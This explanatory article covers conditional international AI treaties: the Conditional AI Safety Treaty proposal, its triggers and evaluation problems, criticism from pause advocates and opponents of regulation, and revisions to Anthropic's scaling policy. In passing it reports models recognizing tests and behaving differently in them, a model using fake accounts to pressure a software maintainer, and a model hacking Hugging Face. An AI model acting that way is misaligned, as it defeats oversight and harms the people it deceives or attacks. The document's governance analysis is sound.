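# Criticisms of conditional AI treaties from pause advocates and from opponents of regulation

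## What a conditional AI treaty is and who objects to it

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states that allows AI developers to keep training more capable models until a defined sign of danger appears, and then requires them to stop. Pause advocates, who want that training to stop now or as soon as possible, object that the sign will come too late. Opponents of regulation, who reject binding limits on AI development now or later, object that the treaty would let an official body stop a useful technology by mistake, perhaps permanently.

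The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed what it called a conditional AI treaty in a TIME essay in November 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued for a pact of the same type, under which Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on when to slow or stop AI development. Proponents see conditional halts as a way to keep most of the benefits of AI and still be able to stop its development.

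### The parts of a conditional treaty

The parties are the states that sign the treaty. The Observatory's version needs at least the United States and China. Any version would probably need both, because their companies train nearly all frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Producing such a model is called frontier training, and it takes very large amounts of computation.

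The trigger is the finding, measurement or event that activates the duty to halt. Wagman's candidates include fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The trigger body is the institution that decides whether the evidence meets the trigger. The Observatory would give this job to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries.

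The parties accept the duty to halt in advance, but it has no effect until the trigger body makes its finding. They accept it early because AI could advance quickly. The TIME essay argued that a single technical breakthrough could put human-level AI within a few months' training time, which would leave little room to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

The condition for resuming may be the hardest part to write, and a treaty that has a trigger but no workable way to resume is close to a ban with a delayed start. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. He expects a multinational body to have trouble green-lighting anything unless its member countries share algorithms and other secrets, which he thinks it will be hard to persuade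 them to do.

### What the trigger has to catch

The original proposal responds to the danger of loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, adds that there would be no clear path to regaining control. It judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

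Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI that then does the same, could shorten the lead time, which is the time between when a trigger is met and when a halt would be too late. If each generation of models builds the next within weeks, a trigger body that needs three months for its tests will be too slow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a series of incidents and warnings from researchers had made this once abstract risk central to public debate by September 2026.

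Nobody can inspect every model, so most proposals set a compute threshold and apply rules to models whose training used more computation than that, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found in proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In a conditional treaty, the threshold normally determines which models need inspection, and only a bad finding triggers a halt.

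The inspectors would need more authority than they have. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, cited this in arguing for an outright ban on superintelligence. A treaty would have to give such bodies a right of access and give their findings legal force. It could also require developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Developers would then have to show that the danger is absent or at least rare, instead of leaving the institute to find it through tests.

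### From no rules to prohibition

An if-then commitment is a promise by a company or state to take a stated precaution if a stated capability appears, and it falls between having no binding rules and having a treaty. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer must have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Several leading companies had adopted policies of this kind by 2024. Such promises can include an escape clause that frees a company if a less careful rival is close to building something more capable. A conditional treaty is partly meant to make that clause unnecessary by binding the rival too.

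An immediate pause is stricter than a conditional treaty. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, would allow developers to train general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they can guarantee the models' safety. Frontier models passed that level long ago. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, is worded more strictly but has a narrower target. Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, as well as strong public support.

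| Policy | When frontier training stops | When it may go on |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | When a developer chooses | When a developer chooses |
| Company if-then commitment | When the company finds a listed capability and lacks the promised safeguards | When the safeguards are ready |
| Conditional treaty | When the trigger body finds that the trigger is met | When the trigger body accepts that the risk is low enough |
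| Immediate pause | Now, above a set level of capability or computation | When developers can guarantee safety |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Now, for work towards superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

Nearly all of these policies contain a condition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the superintelligence statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense because it only requires adequate safety measures first. The practical difference is that while the evidence is unclear, training continues under a conditional treaty that relies on tests but not under a pause. A conditional treaty that demands safety cases falls between the two, and it comes closer to a pause the more strictly the trigger body judges those cases.

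People do not always fit this scale. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the world may need a temporary pause, even one lasting some years, but opposed the American bill as a permanent, unilateral ban.

### What each group takes for granted

Much of the disagreement comes from more basic disagreements about how likely and how near catastrophe is, how far anyone can trust the tests, and what would be lost through delay.

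The best recent estimates of the risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which belongs to neither camp. In its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Some forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to push governments into adopting protective rules before any harm reached that scale, which is roughly the assumption behind a conditional treaty.

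Pause advocates doubt that bet will succeed or think the stakes are too high to make it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Opponents of regulation differ widely on how serious the danger is. Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, thought it remote and compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts a moderate risk to humanity's existence and thinks never building superintelligence would be worse.

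Pause advocates have a good deal of evidence for their doubts about tests. PauseAI's proposal warns against relying fully on evaluations of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict risk afterwards, and notes that models now distinguish a test from real use more often. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compared frontier development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

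Opponents of regulation can also distrust the tests. According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He was criticizing the superintelligence statement, which he feared would end with a consortium of governments building the technology in a sanctioned institution. His question applies to a conditional treaty only after the trigger, when somebody has to show that training can safely resume. Proponents of the treaty reply to both sides' doubts about testing that the methods are new and that safety institutes can improve them.

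The groups may disagree most on the third question, how much harm delay would do. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would very probably start again. wolajacy expects restarting to be hard, arguing that investment drives short-run progress, that investors who lose momentum are hard to win back, and that a pause probably means an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. This was an argument against pausing now, so it applies to a conditional treaty only if the treaty triggers a halt long enough to scare off investors. Carlsmith favors having the option to stop, but worries that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give up ground to authoritarian governments.

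A conditional treaty is appealing because people can sign it without first agreeing on a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments argues that people who expect danger soon will expect real precautions soon, while those who expect it late or never will expect the commitments to require little more than some testing. The argument was about precautions such as safeguards on weapons advice, but it also applies well to a treaty, provided both sides trust the trigger. The primer concedes that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find such a framework cautious enough, and that others doubt whether weighing costs and benefits in advance is ever useful.

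### Four objections and one trade-off

Pause advocates make two main objections. One is that the trigger will come too late, because the tests will miss the danger or there will be too little time left to act. The other is that the treaty legitimizes racing, since any developer that has not yet met the trigger can claim to be following the rules.

Opponents of regulation object that the trigger body will be overcautious or will fall to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of those it regulates or of another organized group. They also call such a treaty a ban in waiting, because officials could set the trigger low or make the condition for resuming impossible to meet.

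It is difficult to answer one group's objections without strengthening the other's case. For a given quality of test, an earlier trigger means fewer missed alarms, in which a dangerous model is not halted, but more false alarms, in which a safe model is halted.

One fear is that a model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A written biology test is quick and cheap, and a model that does badly on it probably poses little danger of this kind. But the researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, pointed out that a model that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than getting a novice through the laboratory work. A treaty that used the written test as its trigger could therefore halt many harmless models. Righetti suggested tests that would convince policymakers and the public,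 such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Such a trial should raise fewer false alarms, but it takes time to recruit people and let them try, and under a conditional treaty training continues in the meantime.

Proponents can answer the objection that the treaty would act too late by adding a "buffer", the Carnegie Endowment primer's word for acting when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is clearly present. Wagman's early indicators serve much the same purpose. Opponents of regulation can then object that the treaty would stop models that cannot yet do anything terrible. If proponents require stronger proof to reassure these opponents, pause advocates can object that such proof will arrive together with the danger. Better tests or a longer lead time would ease the problem for everybody. An earlier trigger helps less against a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently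 in it, since the model may stay below even that trigger.

### Criticism aimed at other schemes

Direct criticism of the treaty is scarce, and some of it consists of short comments on the original essay, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which was posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One LessWrong reader criticized the treaty on lead time, summing up the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized its undefined trigger, complaining that the essay advertised a solution and then left the crucial details to safety institutes.

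Most other criticism was aimed at company promises, immediate pauses or outright bans, so applying it to conditional treaties takes some care. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, for example, describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive, and notes that models have since met or nearly met them while development continued. This is decent evidence that people get used to warning signs, but weaker evidence about a treaty, because nobody had agreed to those triggers and no state had a duty to act on them.

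Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that conditional pauses are not strictly easier to obtain than plain ones, because they require a promise to act on ambiguous evidence, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. But he was writing about company pauses that depend on what other actors do, whereas the trigger in a conditional treaty is a sign of danger. A trigger body would spare each company from having to judge its rivals' intentions, but the evidence about the models could be just as ambiguous, and governments would still have to act on it.

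## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of 2024 and 2025

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, at first wanted an immediate pause. *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, which he wrote in 2023 with PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, urged governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Sixteen months later, in the TIME essay that introduced the conditional treaty, Barten proposed letting training continue until AI came too close to loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, published the treaty's provisions in March 2025. The provisions are recommendations rather than draft articles, and they leave open some questions that a legal text would have to settle.

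### What the treaty would require

The treaty would cover companies and governments, and ideally military models as well as civilian ones. Scholefield and colleagues list its provisions in this order:

1. The parties set a compute threshold and regulate the development of every model above it. AI safety institutes choose the number, decide how to count the computation and revise the threshold over time. There is no exemption for an international research laboratory, although several other proposals would let such a laboratory build models that nobody else may build.
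2. The institutes or other public bodies audit each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals that the institutes approve. The auditors can examine some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes may also demand a safety case that keeps the risk below a stated number.
3. Auditors, who could come from accredited private firms, check the developer's information security, its procedures for managing risk and its "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for an organization that puts safety first.
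4. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses.
5. The parties verify compliance through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centers and their energy use, tracking devices in chips, and inspections on site. The authors consider the records the most feasible method and the devices in chips the least.
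6. States enforce all of this, and they pause a model's development if the institutes find that its risk is unacceptable.

The duty to pause would apply only once the treaty's condition was met, but the audits, reports and inspections would begin when the treaty took effect. The treaty would therefore be more of a burden than Barten suggested in TIME, where he wrote that current AI would be "unaffected". Current AI could be unaffected only if the institutes set the threshold above every existing model.

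The list has no rule for ending a pause, no penalty for a state that ignores a finding and no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. Such disagreements could cause trouble early, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to accept each other's results. China and the United States would then each rely largely on the other country's institute to judge that country's models.

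It was also unclear which Chinese institute that would be. Barten's essay listed China among the countries that had set up an institute, but Scholefield and colleagues reported a few months later that China had no official institute, only five institutions that together fulfilled similar functions. In *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* (2025), published in the South China Morning Post, Barten acknowledged that the existing network of institutes left China out and said that China had to be included.

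### A pitch to both groups

Barten wrote in TIME that many people do not see a pause as "politically palatable", because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to find and the technology can do a lot of good. He said in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, that he supports PauseAI's work. But he would find it hard to pause AI now even if he were king of the world, he said, because it is probably not at the dangerous level yet and there are big economic reasons to continue.

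He argued to governments that a conditional treaty solves two problems. The first is that the United States and China may each be unwilling to regulate AI alone, for fear of giving the other an advantage, and a treaty would bind both. The second is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and a conditional treaty does not require governments to agree on a date.

He also told the podcast's hosts that people who doubt AI will become so capable have no rational reason not to sign. This argument is aimed at opponents of regulation, but it is weak against those who are sure that AI will never escape control. They expect no benefit from the treaty and must regard every possible halt as a false alarm. For them, signing means paying for inspections and accepting some risk that an official body will stop a harmless technology. The argument works better on people who are unsure about the danger,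 or who are confident that the institutes will not make mistakes.

The proposal did not persuade pause advocates. Barten reported "giant support" for a treaty of this kind among people who work on existential risk, but said the activists of PauseAI and a similar group, Stop AI, were "not really on this wavelength". In February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for a global treaty that would pause the development of frontier systems.

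### Whether AI is still far below the danger level

Barten's essay stated in November 2024 that all current AI was "far below loss of control level". He could not have measured how far below, since he left it to the institutes to determine that level. But he was very probably right about the models of the time, since more than a year later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

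Events later in 2026 make Barten's claim harder to defend. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an essay on the case for slowing AI, mentions two incidents. Anthropic's Mythos model used fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer, and an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some commentators compare the behavior to an addiction that models acquire in training, and doubt that it shows a deep misalignment that arises by default. That may be correct, but Barten's claim was about the models' capabilities, not their motives. A model that can break into an outside company's systems or manipulate a stranger has some of the abilities that loss of control would require.

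Experts do not seem to think catastrophe is close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they see a 0.3% chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. So current AI may well still be below the level Barten had in mind, but it is hard to argue that it is far below.

Barten had already used a weaker phrase, "probably not at that level yet", on the podcast in May 2025. He does not appear to have revisited the question in the places where he argued for the treaty. His TIME author page lists nothing after the November 2024 essay, and his latest listed LessWrong post is the May 2025 article on the trade talks.

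The change weakens the case for the treaty with both groups. Opponents of regulation can no longer assume that a halt is far off. Pause advocates can point out that Barten wanted the treaty in place before the next breakthrough, and that two years have passed without a treaty. The US and Chinese governments had only agreed to talk by May 2026, when *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that they would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after a two-year freeze in direct contacts on AI safety. If negotiating a treaty takes years, it will use up the time the treaty was meant to provide.

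### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". They then write that states should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. They do not say what happens if the institutes cannot determine whether the risk is unacceptable.

Suppose the highest acceptable risk of loss of control is 0.002% a year, and an institute concludes after months of tests that a model's risk is between 0.0001% and 1%. The institute is not convinced that the model is acceptable, but it has not found it unacceptable either. The provisions do not settle whether training may continue in this case.

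Results like this would probably be common. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score. They also leave open who should bear the burden of proof. They discuss a proposal for more convincing tests by Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. They also review work by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries must. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that this is not possible in practice.

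Barten's other statements differ on what would trigger a pause. His LessWrong post announcing the provisions, *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), summarized the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. On the podcast, he said that the signatories would pause dangerous training runs if models get too close to a serious threat and "alignment has not been conclusively solved". Alignment is the task of making AI act according to human values.

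| Statement | Condition for training | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Barten and Meindertsma, July 2023 | Above GPT-4's level, regulators must be convinced that a model is safe | Training stops |
| TIME essay, November 2024, on the duty to halt | AI must not be too close to loss of control | Training continues until the institutes find that AI is too close, and then all "potentially unsafe" training stops |
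| TIME essay, on more general AI | The developer must demonstrate a risk below about 0.002% a year | Training stops |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Institutes should be convinced, and states pause after a finding of unacceptable risk | Not stated |
| Barten's LessWrong summary, March 2025 | Institutes must not have found an unacceptable risk | Training continues |
| Podcast, May 2025 | Models must not be too close to a serious threat, unless alignment is conclusively solved | Training continues if the doubt is about closeness, and stops if it is about alignment |

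The version Barten described on the podcast is the most sensible, but the published provisions do not include it. Institutes would have to show that a model is close to dangerous, and only then would its developer have to show that it is safe. Harmless models could go ahead, and doubts about the riskiest ones would favor caution.

Pause advocates can read the provisions as permission to continue training. They require states to pause only after a finding of unacceptable risk, so training can continue while an institute remains unsure. Developers would then have little reason to help make the tests more conclusive, and they could keep training a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test.

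Opponents of regulation can read the same text as a ban. If evaluations cannot certify any system as safe, an honest institute will never be convinced, and every model above the threshold would have to stop on the day the treaty takes effect. The institutes also choose the threshold, so they could extend the halt to far less capable models.

Some of what Barten has written supports the fear that a halt would be very long. Replying to a reader of his LessWrong post, he listed ways to survive without solving alignment, including regulating AI, for instance through a conditional treaty, so that nobody can build an unsafe system. This works only if the restrictions last until alignment is solved. In TIME he doubted that even solving alignment would be enough, because one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. In 2023, Barten and Meindertsma had demanded that developers solve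 alignment "decisively" before crossing the red line, and that somebody also deal with disagreements over human values and with unforeseen side effects.

A month before the treaty proposal, the journalist Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late*, described the Observatory as dedicated to stopping advanced AI "from ever emerging". Barten's own essay is more permissive, since it leaves narrow AI alone and allows more general AI if the risk is low enough. An opponent of regulation could still reasonably ask him what evidence would ever end a halt.

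Dean Ball asked pause advocates much the same thing in March 2026. In questions that the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), he asked which metric an agreement between the United States and China would require someone to meet, and who would decide whether they had met it. His questions were about a pause, not this treaty, but both apply to it. Scholefield and colleagues say who would decide, but leave the metric to the institutes.

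On the podcast, co-host David Wood described nearly the same unclear case, in which a developer says its model has passed the tests, others say the tests were inadequate, and they argue about whether it is responsible to go on. Barten replied that developers are biased, because they own shares and focus almost entirely on making models more capable, so governments should weigh safety against economic benefits. This is a good argument for a public trigger body, but it does not address what that body should do when it cannot decide.

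One more sentence in the treaty could specify what happens when the institutes have not reached a conclusion about a model. It could pause training until they do, or allow training to resume if they miss a deadline. The treaty would lose some support among opponents of regulation if it required the pause, and among pause advocates if it set the deadline. Omitting the rule may make the treaty easier to sign, but the parties would then have to argue about which rule to apply when the first borderline model was already in training.

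### The tolerable risk of 0.002% a year

In the TIME essay, Barten suggested that labs could still develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that their model's risk of loss of control was less than "say, 0.002% per year" (one in 50,000). He called this the safety threshold that people accept for nuclear reactors.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. That is five times as high as Barten's number. They give it only as an example of a quantified limit from another industry, and their provisions do not choose a limit for AI.

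Barten did not give a source for 0.002%. It matches a 2008 estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organization, that core damage would occur about once in 50,000 years of reactor operation in the United States. If that is where the number came from, Barten mistook an estimate of how safe American reactors are for the limit they have to meet. Worldwide, serious core damage was more frequent than either the estimate or the limit. By 2011 it had occurred at 11 of 582 reactors, or about once in 1,300 years of operation.

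Core damage is a grave accident, but its effects can be limited, and operators repaired and restarted five of those 11 reactors. People who lose control of an AI system may be unable to regain it, so applying the same number to both events would mean accepting much greater expected harm from AI. It is also doubtful that a developer could demonstrate a risk that small.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each model or to all models combined. Barten wrote about a lab's risk for "their model". If fifty models each ran a risk of 0.002% a year, and the risks were independent, the total would be about 0.1% a year, or 2% over twenty years. That equals the experts' estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, although theirs covered a broader set of disasters. Pause advocates who find 2% intolerable would have to demand a limit for all models combined, and each new developer would then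 reduce the risk that the others are allowed to take.

### Early objections and Barten's replies

After the objection about racing to the brink, a LessWrong user responded "How, exactly?" to Barten's claim that signatories would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance.

Barten seems not to have answered the questions about the brink and about verification in the discussion, though he answered other comments. One reader complained that he had presented politicians who want to win the AI race as allies of those who want to stop it. He replied that understanding how powerful AI could become is often a first step towards worrying about it. When another reader asked for draft treaty language, he said a paper was on its way.

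The paper answers the question about verification in outline, with customs records, remote monitoring and inspections, but it only partly answers the question about the brink. Audits during development could catch a dangerous model before training ends, which is better than testing a finished product. But the sudden breakthrough that Barten gave as a reason to sign early is also a reason to doubt the trigger, because a model that improves so fast could become dangerous between audits.

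He came close to conceding this on the podcast. He hoped capabilities would advance gradually, giving the public and experts time to become more cautious, and said very fast progress would be "quite dangerous". Pause advocates could fairly reply that a treaty against loss of control also has to work if progress is fast.

Barten changed the original title after a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called it clickbait. He wrote that he still believed there was a solution, but that he was only outlining it and others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause". This fairly answered the complaint about the title but confirmed the reader's point about the trigger, and the March 2025 paper again left that question to the institutes.

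In their notes to the episode, the London Futurists raise the problem of cheating, which may be tempting for commercial or military reasons and hard to detect. One of the hosts pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties, and asked what hope there was for AI, which is harder to detect. Barten called nuclear non-proliferation more or less a success because there has been no nuclear war in 70 years, which he also called "quite a miracle". One of the hosts agreed, citing several near misses, and added that advanced AI becomes cheaper every year while nuclear weapons do not.

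Barten's better answer was that states should regulate the supply chain instead of individual programmers. Frontier chips depend on a few factories and highly specialized suppliers, which governments can find and control. He accepted that regulation would probably be impossible if one person could build dangerous AI on a home computer, and he was skeptical of universal surveillance as a remedy. So the treaty can work only while dangerous models need a lot of rare equipment. Scholefield and colleagues note that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to train a given model, so thresholds would need periodic revision. In a long halt, the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more developers.

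## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the charge of legitimizing the race

Pause advocates object that if an obligation takes effect only after some trigger, it gives developers permission to race in the meantime. The best-documented example is a promise by the AI company Anthropic, which said in September 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, except in two situations that depend on its competitors.

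The people who argued over this policy were discussing companies, and most of them wrote before the Existential Risk Observatory proposed its treaty. Some of their criticism also applies to a treaty, and some of it supports having one.

### How the 2023 policy worked

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defined this type of policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy is an if-then commitment that specifies when a developer must stop deploying its models or making them more powerful until its protections improve. METR expected widespread adoption to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, but thought voluntary commitments would not be enough.

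Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It did so every three months, or sooner if its models' effective computation, which also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold.
2. The tests had to leave a margin. They were supposed to give warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective computation short of the dangerous level.
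3. Once a model reached that level, Anthropic needed the next set of safeguards. At ASL-3, these had to make it unlikely that anyone except a state could steal the model.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording that PC Gamer quoted in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

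Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and the levels beyond it largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Its board had to approve a definition and tests for ASL-4 before the company scaled past ASL-3. If the policy were a treaty, Anthropic would be the only party, and it would decide both when a pause was triggered and when training could resume.

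### The case for conditional promises

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, thought it was the right way to pause. He argued in October 2023 that people who want a pause must have some condition for ending it in mind, so they should ask developers and governments to adopt that condition. He expected both to agree more readily to limits on future models, since they give up possible gains more easily than gains they already have. He added that anyone who wanted a full stop could ask for conditions that were essentially impossible to meet. Opponents of regulation suspect that conditional treaties are meant to bring about a full stop in this way.

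Hubinger did not think voluntary promises would be enough either. He hoped that governments would turn the companies' promises into law, and that researchers would learn to understand models' inner workings before any model could take over. Developers that could not show such understanding would then have to stop scaling.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to refine the idea, had more reservations. His *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) said that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He defended the policies because he thought the most likely alternative was less action. He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk of catastrophe about tenfold, and explained in the comments that this assumed international coordination to regulate AI. His estimate therefore describes something closer to a conditional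 treaty than to Anthropic's policy. One reader guessed that even a strong treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60% to about 50%, partly because a pause of a few years would not be long enough if alignment is very hard. Christiano replied that good policies would require a much longer pause in that case.

Holden Karnofsky held a similar position in *We're Not Ready* (2023), where he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He would have chosen a worldwide pause but was less sure about a partial one, and he saw scaling policies as a good compromise with people who did not share his views. He made the fuller case a year later in the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He answered the "too late" objection with a buffer, meaning early action, and mostly conceded the "too weak" objection.

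In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues recommended that companies make if-then commitments as a stopgap until regulation is complete, and that outsiders scrutinize them. They recommended that governments adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Such rules answer the "too late" objection better than a company can, because legislators would not have to start work after AI reached those capabilities. The rules would still depend on somebody noticing that it had reached them.

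### Whether the promise reassured people too much

The critics made three separate claims: that such a promise reassures the public, that it displaces stronger rules, and that the company can rewrite it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, called the name "responsible scaling policy" misleading because it implied that developers would go on scaling whatever the tests found. He compared the policies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, where an operator sets an acceptable probability of harm and then shows that the plant stays below it. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a number. He argued that politicians would therefore have trouble telling a strict policy from a weak one, and he expected companies to promote weak ones. The forecasters and safety researchers he asked put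 the chance of an ASL-3 system causing human extinction in a given year above 1%, and as high as 5%.

Those answers are far higher than the experts' more recent estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic has used ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 without a disaster, but this is weak evidence, because a risk of a few percent a year would usually not have led to one by now.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, went further in a post written with a co-author who signs as Gabe. Leahy and Gabe accused people in AI safety of loudly endorsing scaling policies while keeping quiet about their belief that AI progress should stop. They called this lying and said the policies served to "safety-wash" the race.

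This was unfair to some of the defenders. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views, and linked to the post in which he called an immediate pause safest. Another commenter, who put the chance of doom at 35%, preferred conditional rules to most kinds of pause. This commenter guessed that an American order in 2024 to pause scaling would lower the chance to 25%, a good regulator enforcing something like scaling policies would lower it to 5%, and a full international pause of ten years or more would lower it to 3%. The commenter had not thought hard about the numbers, but someone who believes anything like them can honestly campaign for conditional rules.

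Still, the critics were probably right that the promise sounded safer than it was. Christiano agreed that the word "responsible" could create a false sense of security, and that people could reasonably refuse to apply it to private companies that cause a 1% risk of extinction. It is much less clear how many people the promise reassured. Leahy and Gabe relied on their own conversations with politicians, investors and others, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

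### Whether it displaced stronger rules

Leahy and Gabe also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They wrote that AI developers then used this argument against them whenever they asked for a halt.

Replying to Campos, Hubinger accepted that existing policies were insufficient, but thought that putting them into law would make better laws easier to pass later. He predicted that opportunities to regulate AI would keep arising in rapid succession as it became more important to the economy.

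Anthropic (2026) assessed the policy's results when it released version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish theirs. Company promises did become law, as Hubinger had hoped, though the legal requirement was to publish a framework. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had otherwise moved slowly and that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

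The claim that company promises displaced government action looks weak on this evidence. The same political change would also have blocked a mandatory pause, and critics would have to show that governments would have gone further if companies had promised nothing. But the defenders' hopes have also gone mostly unmet. Anthropic had expected that reaching a dangerous capability would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and it reported that this mostly did not happen.

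### What became of the promise to pause

The claim that Anthropic could rewrite its promise is by far the best supported. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic only had to get its board's approval and publish the change. By July 2026 it had issued eight revisions, most of which altered the triggers, the tests or the promise itself.

| Version | Change to triggers, tests or safeguards | Promise to stop |
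|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards by itself | Kept |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Kept |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Kept |
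| 3.0, February 2026 | Required safeguards for future models become recommendations to the whole industry | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | As in 3.1 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that speeds up research does not meet the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows | As in 3.1 |

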